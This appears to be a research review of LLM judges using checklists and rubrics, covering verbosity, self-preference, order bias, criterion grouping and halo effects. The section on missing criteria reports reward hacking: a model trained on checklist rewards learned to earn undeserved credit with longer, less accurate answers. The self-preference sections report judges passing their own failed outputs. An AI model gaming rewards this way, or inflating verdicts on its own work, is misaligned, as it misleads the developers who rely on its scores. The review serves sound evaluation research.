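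With a checklist, GPT-5 picked the preferred answer in 75 of 100 pairs, which the significance test shows is far better than chance. But the researchers did not run GPT-5 on the same pairs without a checklist. The checklist helped if GPT-5 would have picked the preferred answer 65 times without it, and did harm if GPT-5 would have done so 90 times. A fair comparison would also have to treat ties the same way, since the 75 wins are 75% of all pairs but 88% of those with a winner.

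The same problem affects their test on news summaries, where GPT-5 using CheckEval's method reached a correlation of 0.819 with expert fluency ratings. Lee and colleagues' best average correlation was 0.55, but the judges, the samples and the range of qualities all differ.

Part of a checklist's benefit may come from the correct answer it contains. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade the same answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams with the full rubric and its official answer, with the official answer alone, and with neither. Reliability, measured as the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with the official answer alone and 0.628 with neither. Removing both also raised scores by 7.4% of full marks.

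Lin's criteria have several levels instead of a yes or no, and no person graded the answers, so the study measures whether judges agree with one another. When a checklist item states the solution, as the one about the derivative did, checklist experiments could also test a judge that receives the solution without the checklist, since it might do just as well.

### Agreement with people and freedom from bias

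A judge can move closer to human ratings by copying a human bias. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between essay length and human scores on ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays. If the correlation is partly due to raters favoring length itself, a checklist that brings a judge closer to their scores could strengthen the judge's verbosity bias.

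No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured verbosity or style bias in the same judge with and without a yes-or-no checklist. The closest evidence, which comes from judges that always had detailed criteria or from scored rubrics, is mixed.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Reliability without Validity* found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench, but every judge used the same pairwise rubric, so the rubric may not have caused the low bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found that adding verbosity had little effect on scores under a detailed scored rubric. Lin found that Claude Sonnet 5's exam answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but scored almost the same on average (0.868 and 0.875), though Lin checked length only with the rubric present.

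Other studies found that longer answers still scored higher when judges rated separate criteria. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a positive correlation between length and judges' ratings, both overall and on each quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had judges both rank medical answers and score them with a rubric. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the rubric score. The rubric didn't remove the association, but places and points aren't comparable, so these figures don't show which format was more sensitive to length.

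Length can also raise a checklist score even when the judge makes no mistakes, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy an item. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500, and both models' scores rose. Some of the rise may reflect useful information in the extra text, but a checklist with no item for concision does not lower the score for unnecessary detail.

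A direct test would be simple to run. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023) compares position, length and self-enhancement bias when the same model judges answers directly and criterion by criterion. A checklist version of this test could use Soumik's padded and markdown pairs. It would also need pairs that differ in quality, because a short checklist that gives almost every answer full marks would produce ties and appear unbiased.

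### Missing criteria and answers that exploit them

A bad answer can score high on a checklist if the judge credits items the answer doesn't meet, or if the list omits a quality the answer lacks. Training a model on checklist scores makes both problems easier to see, because the model learns whatever raises its score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with weighted yes-or-no items as the reward. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same items.

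With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. The whole panel rejected 39% of newly credited items early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of an item, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Splitting compound items would address the first kind, which made up 36% of the mistakes.

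#### More items met, worse answers

A better judge did not solve the problem of missing criteria. The panel of three judges compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the original model. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
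|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Mahmoud and colleagues identify the items as a likely cause. About 90% of the total weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain" items the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" items it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

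This is also the closest available comparison of the same judges with and without a checklist, and the checklist made them favour much longer answers. The comparison doesn't isolate verbosity bias, because the answers differed in content and training had adapted the answers to this kind of checklist. The prompt without the checklist also included instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may explain some of the reversal. No people compared the two models' answers, so the evidence that quality fell comes only from the panel.

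*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a second, similar case. Training raised a model's coverage score by five points, while its appropriateness score fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. The appropriateness score used physicians' criteria that the training had left out. The same judge scored both, so the difference came from the criteria. Without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in nearly all. One answer to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

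Researchers have proposed repairs at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same list twice. The paper measures gaming by counting the items that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects. This count detects undeserved credit, but it can't reveal a quality that neither judge was told to check.

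Using a checklist only for evaluation carries a milder version of the same risk, because repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring model or prompt also favours whatever the checklist rewards. Developers would be more likely to detect this if they kept some criteria out of the checklist used for selection and had people compare a sample of answers without a checklist.

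## Self-preference in yes-or-no judging

A judge that answers narrow questions should have little room to favour its own answers. If an instruction forbids commas and the answer contains one, the answer fails that criterion, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues tested this expectation on twelve judges from 2025 in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. All twelve models also wrote answers, so each one judged its own answers as well as those of other models in its family and of unrelated models.

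The study used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as the ban on commas. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 of its unit tests into criteria, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each one. On both benchmarks, an automatic check supplies the correct verdict. HealthBench has no such check, and some of its criteria are matters of opinion, such as tone.

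### The self-preference ratio

The measure uses only criteria that an answer fails. The overestimation rate is the share of these that the judge wrongly marks as met:

overestimation rate = failed criteria marked as met / all failed criteria

self-preference ratio = rate on the judge's own outputs / average rate on unrelated models' outputs

A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, since the judge may favour those too.

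On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests. As a judge, GPT-5 marked 128 of those tests (38.0%) as passed. It did the same for an average of 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed, so its ratio was about 20. The ratio is that high largely because the denominator is so small. If the rate for unrelated models had been 5%, the ratio would have been 7.6, with no change in how GPT-5 judged its own programs.

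The table compares the ratio with the plain difference between the two rates for six of the judges.

| Judge | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 points | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 points | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 15.8 points | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 points | 1.8 |
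| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 points | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 points | 0.8 |

Llama 4 Maverick favored itself by a larger margin than GPT-oss-120B did, but its ratio is much lower because it was so lenient to all models. A developer should look at both rates and at the number of failures that could be misjudged. GPT-5 failed so few tests that its 128 undeserved passes were only 2.3% of all its tests.

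### Results on the three benchmarks

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but the difference was significant only for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30).

The low IFEval ratios are weak evidence that the judges were fair. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and, as judge, wrongly marked seven of them as met, so its ratio of 1.47 has a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Gemma 3 4B marked 95.8% of unrelated models' failures as met, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if it had marked all of its own failures as met.

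On HealthBench, six judges had ratios significantly above 1, and four, including both Llama judges, had ratios significantly below 1. Pombal and colleagues also calculated the effect on final scores, which are on a 100-point scale. They compared each judge's score for a model with a panel's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference from the panel to allow for general strictness. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points and gave two larger models in its family 8.5 and 5.8. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points.

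Llama 4 Maverick gave itself no bonus. Llama 4 Scout gave itself a bonus of 2.6 points, but unrelated judges gave it 2.5 on average, so this doesn't look like favouritism. After the same adjustment, four other judges scored themselves significantly lower than the panel scored them. A bonus the size of GPT-5's could decide a close ranking, but GPT-5 would have come first here without it, because the panel scored it eight points above the next model.

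### How much of the ratio is favouritism

#### Difficult mistakes

A strong model's mistakes may be subtle and therefore harder for any judge to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the LiveCodeBench programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. If difficulty explained the whole effect, the ratio would fall to about 1 within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in two of the harder groups and 7.4 in an easier one. GPT-oss-120B's ratios in those two harder groups were 1.1 and 2.0, with intervals that included 1, so difficulty may explain much of its overall score.

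A stricter comparison used only tests that two models had both failed. On the 209 such tests for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's. That is far below 20 times, but still a large difference.

Some of this difference may arise because a model that misreads a problem when writing a program misreads it the same way when judging the program, and so approves its own mistake without favouring its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined a related problem in pairwise comparison. When a judge had answered a question wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge still preferred the wrong one. Across 37,448 comparisons with older models, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. The rest seems to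 come from judges being unsure about questions they couldn't answer.

The remaining bias varied widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4% of being the better answer, 23.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On the MATH-500 problems, it showed no excess. An undeserved pass is equally harmful to a developer whether it comes from favouritism or misunderstanding, but an instruction to be impartial can address only the favouritism.

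#### A panel as the reference

HealthBench has no known correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. This tends to hide self-preference, because each judge is compared with a vote that includes a judge from its own family. When they left each judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other judges' ratios hardly changed.

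The panel can also be wrong. On IFEval and LiveCodeBench, where the correct verdicts are known, judges from different families agreed more than chance would predict on criteria that every model had failed, so they must have wrongly passed some of the same ones. On HealthBench, a mistake that most of the panel makes is treated as the correct verdict. If GPT-5 correctly passes its own answer on a criterion the panel marked as failed, the measure counts that as self-preference. Both Claude judges also scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did, though by a smaller margin than GPT-5 did, so some of the extra credit GPT-5 gives itself may be deserved.

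### Checklists against other formats

Pombal and colleagues ran the nine open-weight judges on IFEval in each format. Self-preference was about the same in checklist judging and direct scoring, but much worse in pairwise comparison. They suggest that a judge can more easily recognise and favour its own answer when that answer is shown alongside another model's.

The comparison with direct scoring doesn't cover ordinary ratings from 1 to 10. Every format included the same list of criteria, and the direct score was the fraction of them that the answer met, such as "2/3". Among the checklist formats, asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together, though grouping them reduces accuracy.

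Criteria may have little effect when the judge can override them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from 2026 ranked medical answers from all eight. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Without the scored rubric, on a sample of 100 questions, the difference was 1.26 places. But the ranking didn't have to follow the rubric scores, so the rubric couldn't directly limit the bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked them 2.2 places higher.

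### The most exposed criteria

Pombal and colleagues used a regression to find which HealthBench criteria attracted the most undeserved credit when the judge was grading its own answer. The regression covered 211,872 verdicts and controlled for each judge's leniency and each case's difficulty. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature increases undeserved credit more for the judge's own answers than for others'.

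| Feature of the criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication theme | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals theme | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health theme | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses theme | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative item | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

On a negative item, undeserved credit means the judge missed a fault the panel saw. The effect is tiny, since an odds ratio of 1.08 would raise a 10% rate of undeserved credit to only 10.7%, so drafters have little reason to remove negative items. Rewording "gives unsafe advice" as "avoids unsafe advice" may not help, because the judge still has to find the unsafe advice.

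The estimate for the communication theme is so uncertain that the true effect could be slight or very large. HealthBench also labels criteria by the quality they assess, and those labelled "communication quality" showed no extra self-preference (odds ratio 0.97). These results therefore don't show that every question about tone or clarity is risky. The communication theme may differ in some other way, such as the kinds of conversation it includes.

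The practical response is to write criteria that leave less to the judge's opinion on the exposed themes. For example, "Does the answer respond appropriately to the emergency?" lets the judge decide what is appropriate. If a doctor has confirmed that an ambulance is needed, the criterion can instead be "Does the answer tell the user to call an ambulance now?" The LiveCodeBench results show that precise wording can't remove the bias completely, since a unit test is about as precise as a criterion can be. For criteria like IFEval's, a program can replace the judge, which removes the problem.

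Disagreement between judges can help find weak checklist criteria. On IFEval, self-preference fell when Pombal and colleagues removed criteria on which judges often disagreed. But judges may disagree only because a criterion is hard to check, so a drafter should review such criteria before deleting them. Otherwise, the checklist may lose its most demanding ones.

### Panels from different families

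Another approach is to let several judges vote on each criterion. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict from a panel of five judges, the largest in each family. The table shows the effect on LiveCodeBench, with the panel's ratio measured on the same model's outputs.

| Model | Ratio when it judged itself | Panel's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
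| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The first four reductions are statistically significant, but a lower ratio doesn't always mean fairer judging. Gemma's ratio was already close to 1, and the panel passed Gemma's failures less than half as often as it passed those of unrelated models. Gemma's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

GPT-5's own vote probably explains little of its remaining ratio of 4.18, because it had one vote in five and a wrong pass needed at least two votes from other families. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.10 with the panel, compared with 1.47 when it judged itself. None of the five changes was significant.

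Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to accurate judges on the panel, but their regression doesn't support this. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the panel's ratio, and that average was higher when the members were more accurate.

Adding judges may not improve accuracy much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did about as well as its best member or slightly worse, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

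A cheaper option is a single judge unrelated to any of the models under test. Excluding only the model that wrote the answer isn't enough, because GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 9.0 on GPT-5's programs, higher than the 6.0 on its own. If the test includes every major family, the developer can leave out each family's judge when scoring that family's answers. Different panels then score different answers, so the developer also has to correct for differences in how strict the judges are.

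### Reasoning, instructions and hidden authorship

More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with wide intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 at its default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three set levels of effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92%. The ratio can rise even as accuracy improves if the judge corrects more of its mistakes on other models' answers than on its own. Roytburg and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects in pairwise comparison and made some Qwen judges more biased.

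No published study seems to have tested a specific debiasing instruction against self-preference in checklist judging. The prompt in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* told judges not to infer which model had written an answer, but all eight judges still favoured their own answers. The study didn't run the same prompt without that line, so the line may have reduced the bias a little.

Dividing the verdict into parts has helped somewhat. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five verdicts decided the winner. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of the reduction came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The method is still pairwise comparison, but as with a computed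 checklist score, the judge can't override the separate verdicts.

#### Removing names and labels

Hiding the author's name may do little to reduce self-preference. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* revealed the names on 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges had evidently been responding to something in the answers themselves.

Labelling work as the judge's own has a clearer effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score one another's choices from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But the judges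 scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", regardless of which model had made it.

Model names can also affect scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of the true author. A developer should therefore remove model names as well as "your own" labels, though any bias that comes from the text itself will remain.

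#### Disguising the text

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for a judge to recognise its own writing. Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer to a reading-comprehension question with synonyms, and the judge then compared that answer with a rival's. The change helped judges reject their own wrong answers. GPT-oss-20B chose the rival's correct answer in 31.4% of these cases, up from 28.3%, and Mistral Small 24B in 33.5%, up from 26.8%. Across all cases, including those where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

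A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both were in its own style, made the judge favour its own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Rewriting is also riskier with a checklist, because a synonym could remove a required keyword and a paraphrase could add a forbidden comma.

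## How the order and grouping of criteria change the verdicts

Judging one answer at a time removes the answer-order problem of pairwise comparison, as both Pombal and colleagues and Zhou and Tan point out. But verdicts can still depend on the order of any possible scores or criteria listed in the prompt. They can also depend on whether the judge assesses all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call.

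### Score options as a multiple-choice question

A scored rubric for the fluency of a summary might offer these options:

- Score 1: Very hard to read
- Score 2: Often awkward
- Score 3: Readable, with several awkward sentences
- Score 4: Smooth, with a minor slip
- Score 5: Smooth throughout

Picking a score from this list is a multiple-choice question, so a judge that favors the last option will give too many 5s. The scores alone don't show whether this has happened, because the summaries may deserve their 5s.

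Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separate the two explanations by rotating the list of scores. For a five-point scale, they use ten orders: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the reverse of each. Each score then appears twice in each position. Across the ten orders, a judge that goes only by content will pick each position 20% of the time, even if every summary deserves a 5.

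Six open-weight judges evaluated 2,816 items at temperature zero. The items came from four datasets: chatbot replies from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, short stories from HANNA, and news summaries from SummEval. The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last positions on the summaries.

| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
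| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option over the last on all four datasets, and Gemma 3 27B did the opposite on all four. All the judges read the same prompts, so the prompt layout can't explain the difference. A weaker bias can change direction depending on the material. Gemma 3 12B leaned towards the last option on stories and summaries but towards the first on Vicuna-Bench.

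*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) had already found that reversing or shuffling the five descriptions changed between 19% and 46% of scores across five judges. The range was 19% to 28% for GPT-4o and 32% to 46% for the small Qwen3-8B. Some of those scores would probably have changed anyway if the same prompt had been run again. Reordering also did not always reduce agreement with human ratings. Reversing the list raised GPT-4o's correlation with them on one benchmark from 0.567 to 0.584.

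#### Telling the judge to ignore the order

Xu and colleagues tested whether a different prompt would reduce the bias. They modelled the appeal of each option as the sum of three parts:

appeal = fit to the text + leniency towards that score + preference for that place

The spread of the last part across the five positions measures the position bias. The table compares this spread with the spread under the standard prompt, averaged over the six judges on stories and summaries.

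| Change to the prompt | Position bias relative to the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the order of the options | 0.99 |
| Step-by-step check before the score | 0.92 |
| Second scoring after seeing the score from the standard order | 0.94 |
| Descriptions written as prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale | 0.66 |

The instruction had almost no effect. The worked reference points helped most, perhaps because they clarify the scale and leave fewer close calls that position can affect. Even with them, the bias remained significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

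### The order of the criteria

Many scored rubrics list several criteria and ask for a number from 1 to 5 on each, without saying what each number means. These rubrics have no list of options, but they still have a list of criteria. Xu and colleagues rotated this list as well, with six criteria for the stories and four for the summaries. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list.

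The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest single gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. The order of score options barely affected GPT-OSS-120B, but its average gaps for criterion order were still 0.25 and 0.30, so developers need to test a judge for both kinds of order bias.

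Moving a criterion also changes which scores the judge has written before reaching it, so part of the effect may come from those earlier scores rather than from the criterion's position.

#### When reordering changes the winner

The order of the criteria affects some answers' scores more than others, so it can change which answer ranks first. On the three datasets with four competing answers per prompt, Xu and colleagues ranked the answers by their average score over the ten rotated lists of options, and again by their average over ten runs in the standard order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. If a criterion's place lowered every answer's score by the same 0.25 points, the ranking would stay the same as long as the developer used one order throughout, and only scores from different versions of the prompt would stop being comparable.

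Ties probably account for part of this. At temperature zero, ten runs in the same order give nearly the same whole number each time, so two of the four answers can easily share first place. Averaging over different orders gives fractional scores that break these ties. That would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, with almost no average bias, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. The result shows that an arbitrary choice of order often decides which of two closely scored answers wins, but not that the standard order picked the worse one.

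### How far this applies to yes-or-no items

Most of this evidence comes from scored rubrics, but Xu and colleagues repeated the option test with two, three and nine score levels. They measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is zero when the judge picks every position equally often. With two options, V equals the difference between the two positions' shares of the choices. Gemma 3 27B's V was 0.172, so on average one position received about 59% of the choices and the other 41%. GPT-OSS-20B's was 0.035, or about 52% to 48%. In five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels, so cutting a scale to two options doesn't remove it.

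A yes-or-no checklist item should still be less affected by the order of the options than these two-level scales. Xu and colleagues made the scales by keeping two descriptions from a longer quality scale, and a middling text may fit neither well. That leaves the judge without a clear choice, so position has more influence. A checklist question such as "Does the answer give a reason?" usually has a definite answer. A developer can test for an order effect by changing "Reply yes or no" to "Reply no or yes" and counting how many more verdicts change than when the original prompt is simply repeated.

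The order of the criteria is a more direct concern, because any checklist the judge completes in one call has an order. Xu and colleagues measured its effect only on 1-to-5 scores, which can shift slightly. The same effect should change a yes-or-no verdict mainly when the judge was nearly undecided.

### Averaging over a few orders

Swapping the order of a pairwise comparison covers both possible orders, but five score options have 120 orders and ten criteria have more than three million. Testing a small random sample of these orders gives most of the benefit of testing them all.

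Xu and colleagues compared three ways of spending ten calls on an item: the ten rotated orders, ten random orders, and the standard order repeated ten times. Random orders did about as well as the carefully balanced ones, with correlations with human ratings that differed by at most 0.015. The rotated orders beat the repeated standard order significantly in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The gains were mostly largest for strongly biased judges:

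| Judge | Gain in correlation, stories | Gain in correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.075 | +0.083 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.070 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.076 | +0.011 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.009 | +0.050 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.004 | +0.035 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.021 | +0.018 |

For the judges that benefited from using ten orders, the first three orders produced about two-thirds of the gain, and the first five about 85%. Repeating the standard order ten times produced only 8% of the gain. *LLM Judges as Raters* likewise reports that repeating the same prompt makes a score more stable but no more accurate.

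Some of the benefit of shuffling may come from averaging different scores instead of cancelling a bias. At temperature zero, repeated runs hardly vary, so averaging them could do little to improve results for the standard order. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature for Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation with human ratings of the stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31, while its position bias stayed the same. As a control, a developer could run the standard order several times at a higher temperature and average the scores. If that works as well as shuffling, the judge's problem was coarse scores.

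Li and colleagues advise against listing the options in random order because it makes the scale harder to follow. With one shuffled list, Qwen3-8B's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.509 to 0.483 on one benchmark. This advice is compatible with the recommendation to average several shuffled calls, since each call can be slightly worse while the average is better. But a developer who makes only one call should keep the options in a regular order.

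Averaging over criterion orders gave similar results, significantly improving agreement with people in 6 of 12 combinations. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, where the correlation rose from 0.201 to 0.290. Xu and colleagues tested only open-weight judges, so the size of either bias in the strongest closed models of 2026 remains unknown.

### One criterion per call or all together

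When each criterion gets its own call, the prompt contains no list of criteria, and the judge can't be influenced by verdicts it has just written on other criteria. This takes many more calls, so it matters whether the verdicts improve.

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the two designs in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), using true-or-false criteria. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and GPT-OSS-20B. Each assessed medical and scientific answers from two other models, which makes eight settings. In both designs the judge explained its reasoning before each verdict. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so "accuracy" here means agreement with stronger models rather than with people.

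Grouping all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. The small judge became more lenient, passing more of the criteria that answers met but also more of those they failed. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Grouping also made verdicts less repeatable in seven settings.

Leniency makes answers harder to tell apart. On science questions, the small judge gave tied scores to 26.3% of pairs of one model's answers to the same question with separate calls, and to 63.6% with grouped calls. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the share of ties rose only from 28.9% to 35.9%.

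The small judge's extra leniency was greatest at the beginning and middle of the list and least near the end. Zhang and colleagues compared the same items in both designs, so differences in how easily answers pass the early and late items can't directly explain this pattern. But they kept each list in its original order, so the early items may have been of a kind that grouping affects more, such as broad requirements. Only shuffling the lists would show whether position itself caused the pattern.

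#### Newer judges and human labels

Rao and Callison-Burch compared separate and grouped calls with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on each of their nine human-labelled datasets, making 27 comparisons. Only four showed a clear difference in accuracy. In 16 others, any difference was probably under five points, and the other seven were inconclusive.

Two of the nine sets, answers to chemistry questions and medical replies from HealthBench, use only yes-or-no criteria. Grouping changed accuracy on these sets by between −0.9 and +2.2 points, and none of the six differences was significant. These results are the most relevant evidence for a checklist with a current judge, and they give no reason to expect a large loss of accuracy from grouping.

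Grouping the criteria made a clear difference in four cases, all on sets that mostly use scales. On essays by English learners, it raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 on assistant replies.

The essay gains may be another effect of leniency. Both judges scored the essays well below the human raters, and grouping reduced Luna's average shortfall from 1.28 levels to 1.05. Leniency helps a judge that is too harsh, but Zhang and colleagues' small judge was already passing criteria it should have failed. Even after the gain, Luna's accuracy on the essays was only about 20%.

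Two designs can have similar overall accuracy but give different verdicts on many items. Luna's verdicts differed between the two designs on 24.3% of items, DeepSeek's on 22.6% and Gemini's on 11.6%. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical grouped requests on a sample, 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts changed, respectively. Random variation therefore explains about half or more of the differences between designs. The main runs were also eight days apart, and the providers could have updated the models in between.

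Self-preference is slightly stronger when each call covers only one criterion, which is a small reason to group criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own answer.

### The halo effect

The main argument for scoring each criterion in a separate call is that it may weaken the halo effect, in which one general impression influences every verdict. Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on every criterion. To test for one, a researcher has to control for the essay's real quality and then check whether the remaining errors are correlated across criteria.

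In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit from August 2026, Sunkavalli had twelve judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Halo, measured as the average correlation between prediction errors on different competencies, ranged from .15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

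#### A comparison that reversed

The preregistered plan compared these judges with trained people who had scored English essays. The judges' average halo was .264 and the humans' was .148, so the judges seemed worse by slightly more than the required margin of .10. But the two groups had scored different essays in different languages on different criteria.

Sunkavalli then had eleven judges score two of the English essay sets on the same traits as the human raters. Fitting one model to the judges and raters together reversed the result.

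| Halo | Essay set 7 | Essay set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, calibrated alone | .00 to .07 | .26 |
| Human raters, calibrated with the judges | .36 and .47 | .53 and .59 |
| Judges, calibrated with the human raters | Median .19 | Median .37 |

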